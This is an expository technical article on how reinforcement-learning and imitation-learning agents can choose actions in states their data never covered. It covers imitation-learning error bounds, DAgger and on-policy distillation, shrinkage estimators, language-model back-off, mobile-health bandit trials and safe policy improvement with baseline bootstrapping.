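In the harsh problem, mistakes are permanent, and knowing the right action in one state doesn't help an agent find the right action in another. In real tasks, often neither condition holds, and an agent can then do better than choosing at random.

Rajaraman and colleagues show this for a learner that knows the transition probabilities, meaning where each action leads from each state. The demonstrations alone still leave a tie. Every policy that copies a deterministic expert in the visited states makes the recorded data equally likely, whatever it does elsewhere. Their MIMIC-MD algorithm uses the transitions to break this tie:

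1. It splits the demonstrations at random into two halves and copies the expert in every state that the first half covers.
2. In the second half, it looks at the demonstrations that pass through a state missing from the first half. It records how often they go on to reach each state and take each action at each step.
3. It calculates from the transition probabilities how often each candidate policy would do the same, and picks the policy with the closest match.

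When the expert is deterministic, the loss falls to order |S|H^(3/2)/N. For 100-step episodes, that is a tenfold improvement, ignoring constants. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain the gain with the example of a car that has left the road. A driver who knows where each turn of the wheel leads can steer back, even if no demonstration started off the road. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the exponent 3/2 when there are three or more states, and that MIMIC-MD runs in polynomial time.

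Knowledge of transitions doesn't always help. In another problem from the 2020 work, every action keeps the agent in its starting state for the whole episode, and only the expert's action earns points. The agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which one earns points, so it has to guess in any starting state its training data doesn't cover. Choosing uniformly at random is defensible when the agent knows nothing about which action is best, but it wastes any useful information the agent does have, such as a map of the way back to the road.

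### When one action is catastrophic

The 1/K guarantee doesn't account for how bad the wrong actions are. In the courtyard, the robot has a one-in-three chance of taking the steps each time it chooses at random. But if it waits, it has to choose again, so half of its visits end in a fall.

With a reward of −20 for the steps, choosing uniformly at random had an expected return of about −6.2, better than the −10 from waiting forever. If the fall wrecks the robot and the reward is −200, the expected return of choosing at random is about −92, while waiting still returns −10. An installer who knew only that waiting is safe and that something in the courtyard might be ruinous should tell the robot to wait, even without knowing which of the other two actions is dangerous.

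If the installer did not know even that, choosing uniformly at random would still limit the chance of picking the worst of K actions to 1/K per choice, and no other rule can guarantee a lower chance. But with three actions, a one-in-three chance is little protection when even one fall is unacceptable, and the risk of at least one fall grows with every further choice.

### Newer results on the growth of errors

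Theoretical work since 2024 has shown how much of the H² factor comes from treating every state and step as a separate problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates a result for behaviour cloning, defined here as choosing the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is among the M candidate policies, the loss is at most of order R log(M)/N, where R is the largest possible total reward. H does not appear in the formula.

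This is consistent with the lower bound, because R and M can both depend on H. If the policy may choose any of K actions for every state at every step, there are K^(|S|H) candidates, and the logarithm of that number is |S|H log K. If every step is also worth a point, R equals H and the bound is |S|H² log(K)/N, which contains the earlier H². But if one policy serves for all steps and the whole episode is worth at most 1 point, as when a language model earns a point for a correct final answer, the bound is |S| log(K)/N. The set of candidates would be smaller still if they all treated similar states alike. An agent choosing from such a set can do better than guess in an unvisited state, because its data from other states count as evidence there.

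The 1/K guarantee disappears when actions are continuous, because K is then infinite. A steering angle, for example, is a real number, so an agent can almost never match the expert exactly, even in a recorded state. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the physical system is stable, because of feedback between the system and an imperfect policy.

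*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this growth. The remedies in its title are committing the agent to several actions at a time and gathering more exploratory data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also supports better data, since expert demonstrations with good coverage avoided the problem even in unstable systems.

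### Training on the states the agent reaches

Another way to deal with unvisited states is to have fewer of them. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, trains the agent on states it reaches by itself. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which the agent runs its current policy, an expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches, and the agent adds these answers to its data and retrains. If the robot enters the courtyard by mistake during training, the expert's answer is "go ahead", and the training data then includes the courtyard.

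In the worst-case theorem, DAgger has no advantage over behaviour cloning because the agent can never leave the bad state. DAgger can do better when mistakes are repairable. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) study tasks in which one wrong action loses at most μ points if the expert takes over afterwards. An agent that errs with probability ε at each of H steps then loses at most μεH points. With ε = 0.001, H = 100 and μ = 2, that is 0.2 points, compared with about 4.9 when the agent never recovers. This bound requires the error rate to be at most ε in the states the agent itself reaches. DAgger collects the expert's answers in those states, while demonstrations cover only the states the expert reaches.

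DAgger needs an expert to be available throughout training, and a human expert may find the work awkward. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so good corrections are hard to give. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert takes control when the system becomes unsafe and hands it back afterwards.

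Researchers still disagree about why this kind of training helps. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) point out that its apparent advantage disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. They find a different benefit when the learner cannot. If it can query the expert in states it reaches itself, it only has to represent how good each action is under the expert's policy, which can be much simpler than the policy itself. They also prove that this is not enough for a learner that has only recorded demonstrations. In their simulations, an algorithm built on this idea outperformed both DAgger and behaviour cloning, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

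Sriraman and colleagues offer another explanation, that experts make mistakes. In their model, the expert makes a random mistake with probability η at each of the H steps in an episode, and the learner tries to do as well as the expert would have without those mistakes. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed by a learner that has only recordings is proportional to (1 − η)^−(H+2). With η = 0.05, that factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200. If the learner can instead ask the same fallible expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only with H², so doubling the length of the episode multiplies that number by four.

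### On-policy distillation for language models

A language model's state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Almost every long text is new, so the model often has to act in states its training data never covered. If only one token is right, a uniform random choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 would find it about once in 100,000 tries. Developers therefore don't rely on random choice and instead train the model on the states it will meet.

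Ordinary distillation trains a small "student" model on texts that a stronger "teacher" wrote. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it drifts ever further from the states it saw in training, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has more than ten specialised teachers, among the models trained this way. It also cites a report on the Qwen3 models, in which the method took roughly a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

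Sriraman and colleagues trained small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, one step at a time. With a reliable teacher, most methods worked and behaviour cloning learned fastest. They then gave the teacher a 20 per cent chance of error at each token and made everything after its first error random. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation both learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Their own variant, in which the student always writes its most likely token while the teacher scores it, reached perfect accuracy. So training on the student's own states was not enough by itself when the teacher was this unreliable.

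*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger does not carry over directly to agents that use tools over many steps, because many actions can be judged only later and the teacher may be wrong. Its method filters out the teacher's errors and lets the student continue on its own after each correction.

A teacher's advice can still help after a student has strayed far, though developers often assume it becomes worthless. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this by letting the teacher take over late in an episode, in the states where an untrained student disagreed with it most. In every environment, the teacher did better from those states than the student had, and it rescued many of the episodes. In these states, unlike the bad state in the lower bound, a good choice could still save the task, but an agent choosing uniformly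 at random would usually miss it.

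## The case for using averages from other states or other users

An agent in a state it has never visited often has results for the same actions in other states. If a robot has opened most doors in a building by pushing them, it can reasonably push the next one. Statisticians call this kind of borrowing shrinkage. It pulls an estimate based on little data toward an average over many states or users. With no data from the state or user in question, the estimate equals the average.

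### Why averages improve noisy estimates

Suppose a company tests five versions of a button, and 2.0, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 3.0 per cent of users click on them, each with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The top result probably reflects luck as well as merit, so 3.0 is more likely to be above that version's true rate than below it. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that when there are enough groups, another estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the observed means, whatever the true means are.

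Willard James and Stein published such an estimator in 1961. Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, use a version that needs at least four groups:

estimate = m̄ + (1 − ξ)(m − m̄), where ξ = min[σ²(K − 3)/S, 1]

Here m is a group's observed mean, m̄ is the mean of all K groups, σ is the standard error, and S is the sum of squared distances from m̄. For the five buttons, m̄ is 2.5 and S is 0.52, so ξ is 0.09 × 2/0.52, or about 0.35. The top estimate falls from 3.0 to 2.83, and the bottom one rises from 2.0 to 2.17. ξ is roughly the share of the spread that noise could explain, so noisier data move the estimates closer to m̄.

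Empirical Bayes, which Herbert Robbins named in the 1950s, leads to the same formula. It treats the true rates as draws from a population and estimates the population's mean and spread from the data. Those estimates set the prior for each group, which an ordinary Bayesian would have to choose in advance.

### How much weight the average gets

For an agent that has tried action a in state s n times, the shrinkage estimate is

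n/(n + k) × local mean + k/(n + k) × population mean for action a.

This follows from a model with two sources of variation. Suppose the true value of the action differs from state to state, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². Within one state, single results vary around the true value with variance σ². Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The mean m of n local results has precision n/σ², and the population mean has precision 1/τ², so

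estimate = [(n/σ²) m + (1/τ²) μ] / [n/σ² + 1/τ²].

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ² and writing k for σ²/τ² gives the formula above. The population mean therefore counts as much as k local tries. k increases as single results get noisier or the states become more alike.

When each try either succeeds or fails, the usual model is the beta-binomial, in which each state's success rate is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. After x successes in n tries, the estimated success rate is (α + x)/(α + β + n). This is the same formula as before, with k = α + β and a population mean of α/(α + β). The prior has the same effect as adding k imaginary tries, α of them successful, and k is again the average noise variance divided by the variance between states.

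An agent can estimate k from its own data. Suppose it has tried an action 20 times in each of many states, with an average success rate of 0.6, and the success rates in individual states have a variance of 0.0327. If noise from having only 20 tries per state accounts for 0.0109 of that variance, the remaining 0.0218 is real variation between states. The noise variance of a single try is 20 × 0.0109, or 0.218. Dividing that by 0.0218 gives a k of 10.

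### A robot at a new door

Suppose a robot has tried three ways of getting through many doors. Pushing worked on 60 per cent of tries, ringing the bell on 50 per cent, and waiting for somebody to open on 20 per cent. Let k be 10 for all three. At a door the robot has never tried, n is 0, so the estimates are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the robot pushes. If new doors resemble the old ones, pushing works 60 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for choosing among the three with equal probability.

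Suppose pushing this door works once and then fails four times:

| Pushes so far | Local mean | Estimate for pushing | Estimate for ringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.636 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.467 | 0.500 |

The last estimate for pushing is 5/15 × 0.2 + 10/15 × 0.6 = 0.467, so the robot switches to the bell. If k were 100, meaning that doors hardly differ, the estimate would be 0.581 and the robot would keep pushing. If k were 2, the estimate would be 0.314.

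The beta model also shows how often the action with the best average is the wrong choice for a particular door. With k = 10 and success rates that vary independently, ringing succeeds more often than pushing at about 32 per cent of doors, and waiting does so at about 2.5 per cent. Pushing is therefore the best choice at roughly two-thirds of new doors, while choosing uniformly at random would pick the best action at one-third.

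The robot does worst at a door that opens only if it waits. Its estimates for pushing and ringing take 20 and 15 failures, respectively, to fall to 0.2, its estimate for waiting. Unless it also explores, the robot therefore makes about 35 failed attempts before it tries waiting.

An agent that relies on averages also loses the 1/K guarantee it would get from choosing uniformly, because pushing could fail at every new door. Averages cannot help in Rajaraman and colleagues' hardest problem, where the right action in each state is drawn independently at random. The case for averages rests on the belief that real states have something in common, and that the unvisited ones are not missing from the data for a reason that makes them different.

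### One average per action, or one for all

The example worked because the robot kept a separate average for each action. If it had kept a single average over all its tries, pushing, ringing and waiting would all have the same score at a new door (0.433 if it had used the three methods equally often). A common average creates the same kind of tie in MOSS when a state is missing from the latest records. The tie can also persist after the robot starts trying actions at the new door. Five pushes with a mean of 0.2 would lower the estimate for pushing to 0.356, but ringing and waiting would still be tied, even though one has worked far more often than the other.

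A common average is still useful when the agent has tried every action. Suppose one action has succeeded on its only try and another on 80 of 100. The first has the higher raw mean, 1.0 compared with 0.8. Shrinking both means toward the common average of 0.433 with k = 10 gives 0.485 and 0.767, a more sensible order.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that pulls each action's predicted reward toward the mean reward of all actions in the same context. When the predictions were noisy, a moderate pull toward the mean gave better estimates of a policy's value. But as the weight on the mean approached 1, the effect cancelled out across actions.

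Averaging each action's scores separately works only for actions the agent has tried somewhere. The delivery robot's table held −0.75, 1.5 and 7.5 for going ahead in the three visited places, an average of 2.75. With that average in the courtyard row, the robot would correctly go ahead. But it had never turned left or waited anywhere, so those actions would keep the programmer's zeros. If the average for going ahead had been negative, the two untried actions would have scored higher.

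One remedy is to estimate an action's effect using data from other actions that share its parts. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives the example of a trial with many candidate drugs, each a mixture of known components. The model learns a parameter for each component and weights it by the dose, so data about one drug also improve the estimates for others with the same ingredients, and the model can score a mixture that no patient has taken. Bakshy and Sekhon suggest something similar for web experiments that combine different images, wordings and buttons. Future estimators could shrink the estimate for each combination toward the sum of its parts' separate effects, instead of toward one mean for all combinations.

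### Which states to average over

An average over all doors ignores that some doors resemble the new one more than others. A hierarchical model accounts for this by averaging at several levels. Suppose the robot has made 20 pushes in this building with a mean of 0.9, and the average over all buildings, 0.6, is given the weight of 10 pushes. A new door in the building then starts from an estimate of 20/30 × 0.9 + 10/30 × 0.6 = 0.8 instead of 0.6.

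Grouping similar states is simpler, because the agent keeps one estimate for the whole group. *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines the error of a grouping as ε if the best achievable values of any two state-action pairs in the same group differ by at most ε. In the delivery robot's building, going ahead is worth 8 from both the corridor and the courtyard, and waiting is worth 6.2 from both. Turning left is worth 6.2 in the corridor but −20 in the courtyard, where it leads down the steps, so a single group for turning left would have an error of 26.2. Because the definition applies to state-action pairs, the robot could group the two places for going ahead and for waiting, but not for turning left.

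Chen and colleagues prove that for their algorithm, the loss due to grouping is at most of order ε per step. They also show that, apart from this loss, each agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when N agents share data. A hundred robots that pooled their experience would then each have about a tenth of the regret of a robot learning alone.

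Nearest-neighbour methods form a new group of similar states around each unfamiliar state. Blundell and colleagues' 2016 agent, Model-Free Episodic Control, stores the returns that followed each state it has seen. For a new state, it estimates each action's value by averaging the returns for the most similar stored states. Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018), in *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation*, note that this very simple agent beat deep networks by a wide margin early in learning.

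The VaST agent turns each camera image into a string of binary digits. If it has never taken some action in the current state, it finds the strings that differ from the current one in the fewest digits and averages that action's value over them, giving more weight to those it has more experience with. For example, if the nearest strings have values of 6 and 2 for going forward, and the agent has three times as much experience with the first, it estimates a value of 5 for going forward in the new state. Because the agent does this for each action separately, it can rank actions in a state it has never seen before.

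This evidence concerns states that really are new. In the 3D mazes that Corneil and colleagues used, an agent saw exactly the same image as in an earlier episode no more than 0.3 per cent of the time. In one test, they trained VaST in a T-shaped maze with one arm blocked, then moved it once along a fixed 20-step path out of that arm. VaST gave the new states sensible values without any change to its neural network, because the path ended in states it already knew and planning passed their values back along the path. However, planning and the network's grouping of similar images accounted for much of this success, so these results do not isolate the effect of the neighbour rule.

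Kernel methods replace the cut-off between neighbours and other states with weights that fall gradually with distance. A Gaussian process, a common kernel model, also has a prior mean, and its estimate returns to that mean far from all data. If the programmer gave every action the same prior mean, the actions again have nearly equal estimates in the states least like the data.

### Back-off in language models

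Early language models had the same problem. They predicted the next word from counts of short word sequences, and many valid sequences never appeared in their training text. Slava Katz's 1987 back-off method handles this by using a shorter context. If "purple kettle" is not in the training text, the model drops "purple" and uses counts of the words that followed "kettle". If "kettle" is missing too, it uses the overall frequency of each word.

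When the text contains the context but not a particular next word, the model must still assign that word a probability. Katz used the Good–Turing estimate to lower the probabilities of the observed words slightly, then divided the freed probability among the unseen words according to the shorter context. Other methods always blend the estimates from the long and short contexts, giving the long one more weight as its count grows, much as n/(n + k) does.

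Back-off breaks ties because each shorter context still has a separate probability for every word. A model that gave all unseen words equal probability would leave them tied, just as a single average leaves the robot's actions tied. An agent could also back off. If the delivery robot's state included its location, the time of day and its battery level, it could ignore the battery level when the full combination was new, and then the time of day if necessary. The order matters, because ignoring the location first would average over places where the same action has very different results.

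The last step of back-off uses a word's overall frequency, which can mislead. "Francisco" may be frequent, but it nearly always follows "San", so its overall frequency is a bad guide to how likely it is to follow an unfamiliar word. In 1995, Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney addressed this by counting how many different words come before a word instead of how often it occurs. An agent's averages can mislead in the same way if an action's good record comes from a single, often-visited state. Averaging over states instead of tries reduces this problem.

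### Online experiments

Bakshy and Sekhon tested shrinkage on 17 experiments that Facebook ran between April and June 2017. Each experiment compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message, such as a request to update an email address, and together the experiments involved more than 20 million people. Bakshy and Sekhon treated the measured response rates as the true rates, then simulated new experiments with a fifth of the original sample size. Shrinkage lowered the total squared error by about 15 per cent on average and by about half in two experiments. It did not raise the total error in any of the 17, although the estimates for some unusually good or bad versions became less accurate.

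They then used Thompson sampling to simulate experiments that adapt as results come in. This method draws a random value for each version from the range that the data support and tries the version with the highest draw, so versions with a better chance of being best get more tries. To apply shrinkage, they fitted a beta distribution to the success rates of all the versions and added its two parameters to each version's counts of successes and failures. By the end, shrinkage usually made users 5 to 10 per cent more likely to see the best version, and as much as 30 to 40 per cent more likely in two experiments. Early on, it often made them less likely to see the best version, because it spread the tries over several good ones.

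These results support shrinkage when data are sparse, but they do not directly test it on unvisited states, because every version had data from an initial round of testing. The method moved all the estimates toward the same mean. It would have assigned that mean to any version with no data, so untested versions would have tied.

Researchers have found a similar benefit in training language models to solve problems with checkable answers. Developers often sample 16 or fewer responses to each prompt, so each prompt's average reward is uncertain. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pull that average toward the mean of all prompts in the batch. The best weight on the batch mean is v/(s + v), where v is the noise variance of a prompt's average and s is the variance between prompts. For n responses this equals k/(n + k), the same weight as before. With 64 questions per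 batch and four responses to each, their method beat the version without shrinkage on mathematics benchmarks. A common mean is harmless here because training only subtracts it from the rewards as a baseline and does not use it to rank the responses.

*$V_{0.5}$* (2026) partly replaces the batch mean with a prediction from a general value model. The prediction's weight is (1/n)/(Δ² + 1/n), where n is the number of samples and Δ is the prediction's estimated error, so the weight falls quickly as that error grows. The paper proves that the systematic error from this adaptive weighting is at most 1/√n, or 0.25 with 16 samples.

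### New users of mobile-health apps

Health apps that prompt people to walk or brush their teeth have to use data from other users, because an app may make only a hundred or so decisions for each person during a trial and has no data on a new participant. The app can learn about each user separately, treat everyone alike (full pooling), or start from the average user and adjust to each person as data arrive (partial pooling).

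*IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) takes the third approach. It predicts the effect of a message using a set of weights for each user, equal to the population's weights plus a personal deviation. It estimates from the data how much people differ. If they hardly differ, everyone's estimates are close to those from full pooling. If they differ greatly, each person's estimates depend mostly on that person's own data.

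The researchers used an earlier trial of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, to build simulations with 32 users for ten weeks each. IntelligentPooling had 26 per cent less regret than the leading alternative. In one version, half the users benefited from a walking suggestion in 75 per cent of situations and the other half in 25 per cent. IntelligentPooling sent suggestions 59 per cent of the time to the first half and 36 per cent to the second. Full pooling treated the two halves almost the same, sending suggestions 49 and 46 per cent of the time.

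Tomkins and colleagues also ran the algorithm for ten people in a 90-day HeartSteps trial. Each person had at most 450 decision points, and the app could use only about 23 per cent of them. A model that learned separately from each person's data barely changed from its starting point, while the pooled models did change. The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers say they cannot claim the method improves health.

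Later simulations suggest that partial pooling adds little to full pooling. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *reBandit*, developed a partial-pooling algorithm for MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis. They ran 500 simulated trials in each of 15 settings, with 120 users and 60 decisions per user. The reward measures engagement with the app, and the highest possible total is 180 points. Three of the settings give a fair picture:

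| Simulated setting | Partial pooling | Full pooling | Random, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages barely help, users do not tire of them | 128.54 | 127.78 | 127.83 |
| Messages help a lot, users do not tire of them | 132.25 | 132.21 | 131.05 |
| Messages barely help, all users tire of them quickly | 119.55 | 119.60 | 110.29 |

Both kinds of pooling clearly beat random choice when too many messages did harm, but they always differed by less than one point. Ghosh and colleagues point out that adding stronger effects made their simulated users more alike, so real users might gain more from partial pooling. They also report that they could not get IntelligentPooling's published code to run, and say the algorithm is not stable enough for a live trial. Tomkins and colleagues had found it stable in their pilot, though with far fewer users.

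According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the real MiWaves trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants. They all used the same algorithm, so the trial could not show whether partial pooling works better. It could not have revealed much about unvisited states either, because the algorithm uses three yes-or-no features, which give only eight states, and the participants had over 7,000 decision points between them. A state might be new to one user but would hardly ever be new to the whole group.

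The Oralytics trial, which sent prompts to brush teeth, used full pooling. It enrolled 79 people for 70 days each between September 2023 and July 2024. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to each of the 72 participants with usable data and simulated the trial 500 times. The average brushing score was 69.72 with full pooling and 69.38 with separate learning. This difference of half a per cent is more than chance would explain, but there was no clear difference for the quarter of participants with the lowest scores.

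The Oralytics algorithm multiplies a few features, such as time of day and recent brushing, by coefficients that all participants share. It can therefore compare sending a prompt with not sending one even for a combination of features that no participant has shown before, although Trella and colleagues did not test such cases separately. When a technical fault prevented the system from building a participant's schedule, it ignored these estimates and sent each prompt with probability 0.5. The designers could have used the group's average as the fallback instead.

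*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT, a 36-week trial for heart patients in rehabilitation, scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. About 75 participants will receive activity suggestions from an algorithm that uses the results of an earlier trial as its starting estimates for each person, but for the first week the app will choose among its options at random with equal probability.

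Liu and colleagues tested their designs in 200 simulated trials, with users modelled on 28 people from the earlier trial. The standard algorithm did no better than randomly sending suggestions half the time. Only one design did better, and its gain was small unless the suggestions had strong effects. That design divided each weekly reward among the 12 decisions before it and gave extra credit when users seemed to find the app more useful. Because all the designs used starting estimates from other people, the simulations do not show how much those estimates contributed, but borrowed estimates were not enough to beat random choice with feedback this sparse.

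*Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) reports a similarly uncertain result from a randomised live test of recommendations that started from an earlier group's data. Of the 713 people who registered for the quiz app, 211 answered enough questions for the main analysis. The test measured how much users' scores changed between an early and a late period, and only 52 people in the four largest user groups completed both. Among them, the treatment group improved by 0.062 more than the control group (p = 0.043). When users from all groups were included, the difference fell to about 0.03 and could easily have been due to chance.

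New users may also differ from the old ones. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports that the target population, technology and message content all changed across the four HeartSteps deployments. So an average from one deployment describes people who received somewhat different messages than the next group will.

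## The case for copying the policy that gathered the data, or asking a person

Whoever gathered an agent's data already had a policy for choosing actions, usually one that worked well enough to keep. In a state the data don't cover, a new policy can do whatever the old one would have done. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) argue for this in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* on the grounds that a bad update could do harm for a long time. A company may install one policy on many devices that it can't patch quickly, and in crop management or clinical tests the results of a decision can take years to appear. The existing policy has a known record, so a new one should depart from it only where the data justify the change.

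Researchers call the existing policy, normally the behaviour policy, the baseline. The goal of safe policy improvement is to find a new policy that, with high probability, does at least as well as the baseline, apart from a small permitted loss.

### How SPIBB works

The method of Laroche and colleagues, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), has four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of state and action occurs in the data.
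2. Put every pair with a count below a threshold m into a set of poorly sampled pairs.
3. For each pair in that set, copy the baseline's probability exactly.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. Re-estimate the values under the new policy and repeat this step until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a robot in a larger building reaches a junction where its installer's rule chooses at random, with the probabilities below. The log contains 45 visits to the junction, and m is 10.

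| Action | Times in log | Baseline probability | Estimated value | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 25 | 0.55 | 4 | 0 |
| Turn left | 16 | 0.35 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Wait | 4 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.10 |

Waiting has the highest estimated value, but that estimate comes from four tries, so SPIBB leaves the probability of waiting at 0.10 and moves the other 0.90 to turning left. An agent that trusted the estimates would always wait. If the four tries were lucky and waiting is actually worth 0, that agent earns nothing at the junction, while the baseline earns 4.3 and SPIBB earns 5.4.

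Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a poorly sampled action but not raise it. If the estimate for waiting had been 1, this variant would never have chosen to wait. It has no proven guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

SPIBB can't improve a baseline that never varies. If the delivery robot's old policy was "always go ahead", its log contains no examples of the other two actions, so SPIBB keeps their probability at zero and the new policy is identical to the old one.

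### The guarantee and its size

Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return falls short of the baseline's by at most

ζ = [4V/(1 − γ)] √[(2/m) log(2|S|K · 2^|S|/δ)] − G.

V is the largest possible return, |S| the number of states, K the number of actions and γ the discount rate. G is the new policy's improvement in a model of the environment built from the data. A higher threshold m shrinks the first term but leaves fewer actions open to change, which tends to shrink G.

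At realistic thresholds, the guarantee rules nothing out. One of the paper's test problems is a grid with 25 states, four actions, a discount rate of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With m = 20 and δ = 0.1, the first term of the bound is about 126, but the baseline earns only 0.4 on that grid, so no policy could fall short of it by more than 0.4.

Much of the excess comes from the factor 2^|S|, which allows for any action leading to any state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove this factor by treating each transition as a chain of yes-or-no questions (did the agent arrive in state 1; if not, in state 2; and so on). Each question has only two answers, so its probability is easier to estimate, and the chain gives the same values as the original transition. The number of tries each pair needs then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in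 proportion to it.

For 100 states, four actions, a permitted loss of 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence, the original formula requires about 100 million tries of each state-action pair, and the new one about 21 million. A further refinement still leaves the figure above 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice. But their work lowers the threshold for the same formal guarantee, and on the grid this let SPIBB begin to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) also aims to reduce the data SPIBB needs, by using parametric structure.

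So the case for SPIBB in practice rests on experiments, with the threshold as a setting to tune.

### Replacing the threshold with a budget

With m = 10, SPIBB treats an action tried nine times as if there were no evidence about it, but treats ten tries as enough. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead lets the probability of every action change, within a limit. The size of each change is multiplied by a weight proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action was tried, and the sum of these weighted changes in a state may not exceed ε.

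At the junction, leaving out a constant, the weights on changes in probability are 0.2 for going ahead, 0.25 for turning left and 0.5 for waiting. Each unit of probability moved from going ahead to waiting adds 0.7 to the total that ε limits and gains 5 in estimated value. Moving it to turning left instead adds 0.45 and gains only 2, which is a smaller gain relative to the amount added. With ε = 0.07, the new policy therefore waits 20 per cent of the time instead of 10. If waiting is really worth 0, this lowers the value of the junction from 4.3 to 3.9. SPIBB would not have allowed this change, whereas the limit only keeps it small.

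The soft version has a weaker guarantee. The loss it permits grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), and the proof relies on an assumption about how model errors in one state relate to those in the next. Wienhöft and colleagues report that this assumption rarely holds.

### What the experiments found

A method can do well on average and still occasionally do very badly, so Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with fresh data and also averaged the worst 1 per cent of runs. Ordinary learning from the log beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log might record them only once or twice, and the learner based its policy on these chance results. The variant of SPIBB that only lowers probabilities stayed above the baseline even in its worst runs.

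On randomly generated problems with 50 states, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs when the baseline was close to optimal. Ordinary learning did better, both on average and in the worst runs, when the baseline was barely better than choosing actions uniformly at random, and SPIBB kept copying the baseline's poor choices for too long when data were scarce.

SPIBB also worked with a neural network, on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. Over 300 runs, a standard deep Q-network did much worse than the baseline. With a threshold of 8 or more, SPIBB beat the baseline even in the worst tenth of its runs.

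### When the whole state is missing from the log

In an unvisited state every action has a count of zero, so SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities for all of them. The soft version does the same, because its penalty for any change is infinite. The estimated values play no part in the choice, so there is no tie to break.

If the baseline is a program, the agent can run it. The installer's rule for the delivery robot is "always go ahead", which applies in the courtyard even though the rule doesn't mention it. A robot that follows the rule goes to the lobby and then the desk, for a return of 8.

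That good result was partly luck. The rule never took the robot into the courtyard, so its record contains no evidence about how well it does there. If the steps lay straight ahead instead of to the left, the robot would go down them every time. In such a state, SPIBB can offer a new policy that does no worse there than the old one would have. The new policy could still do worse overall by entering the state more often, but it can only favour actions with at least m recorded tries, and those tries show where an action usually leads. With m = 20, a next state that comes up one time in ten has about a 12 per cent chance of never appearing in the 20 tries.

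Often nobody can run the baseline policy. Dialogue logs and medical records contain people's actions but not the rule they followed, so researchers have to estimate that rule from the same data. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it the same way as the imitation learner MIMIC-EMP, using the observed action frequencies in visited states and giving every action equal probability in unvisited ones.

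So in an unvisited state, copying the baseline means choosing at random. The robot in the courtyard would have an expected return of −6.2 instead of 8. Nothing in the data supports the uniform default over any other. Simão and colleagues mention a Bayesian prior as an alternative. One way to build it would be to take an average for each action over other states.

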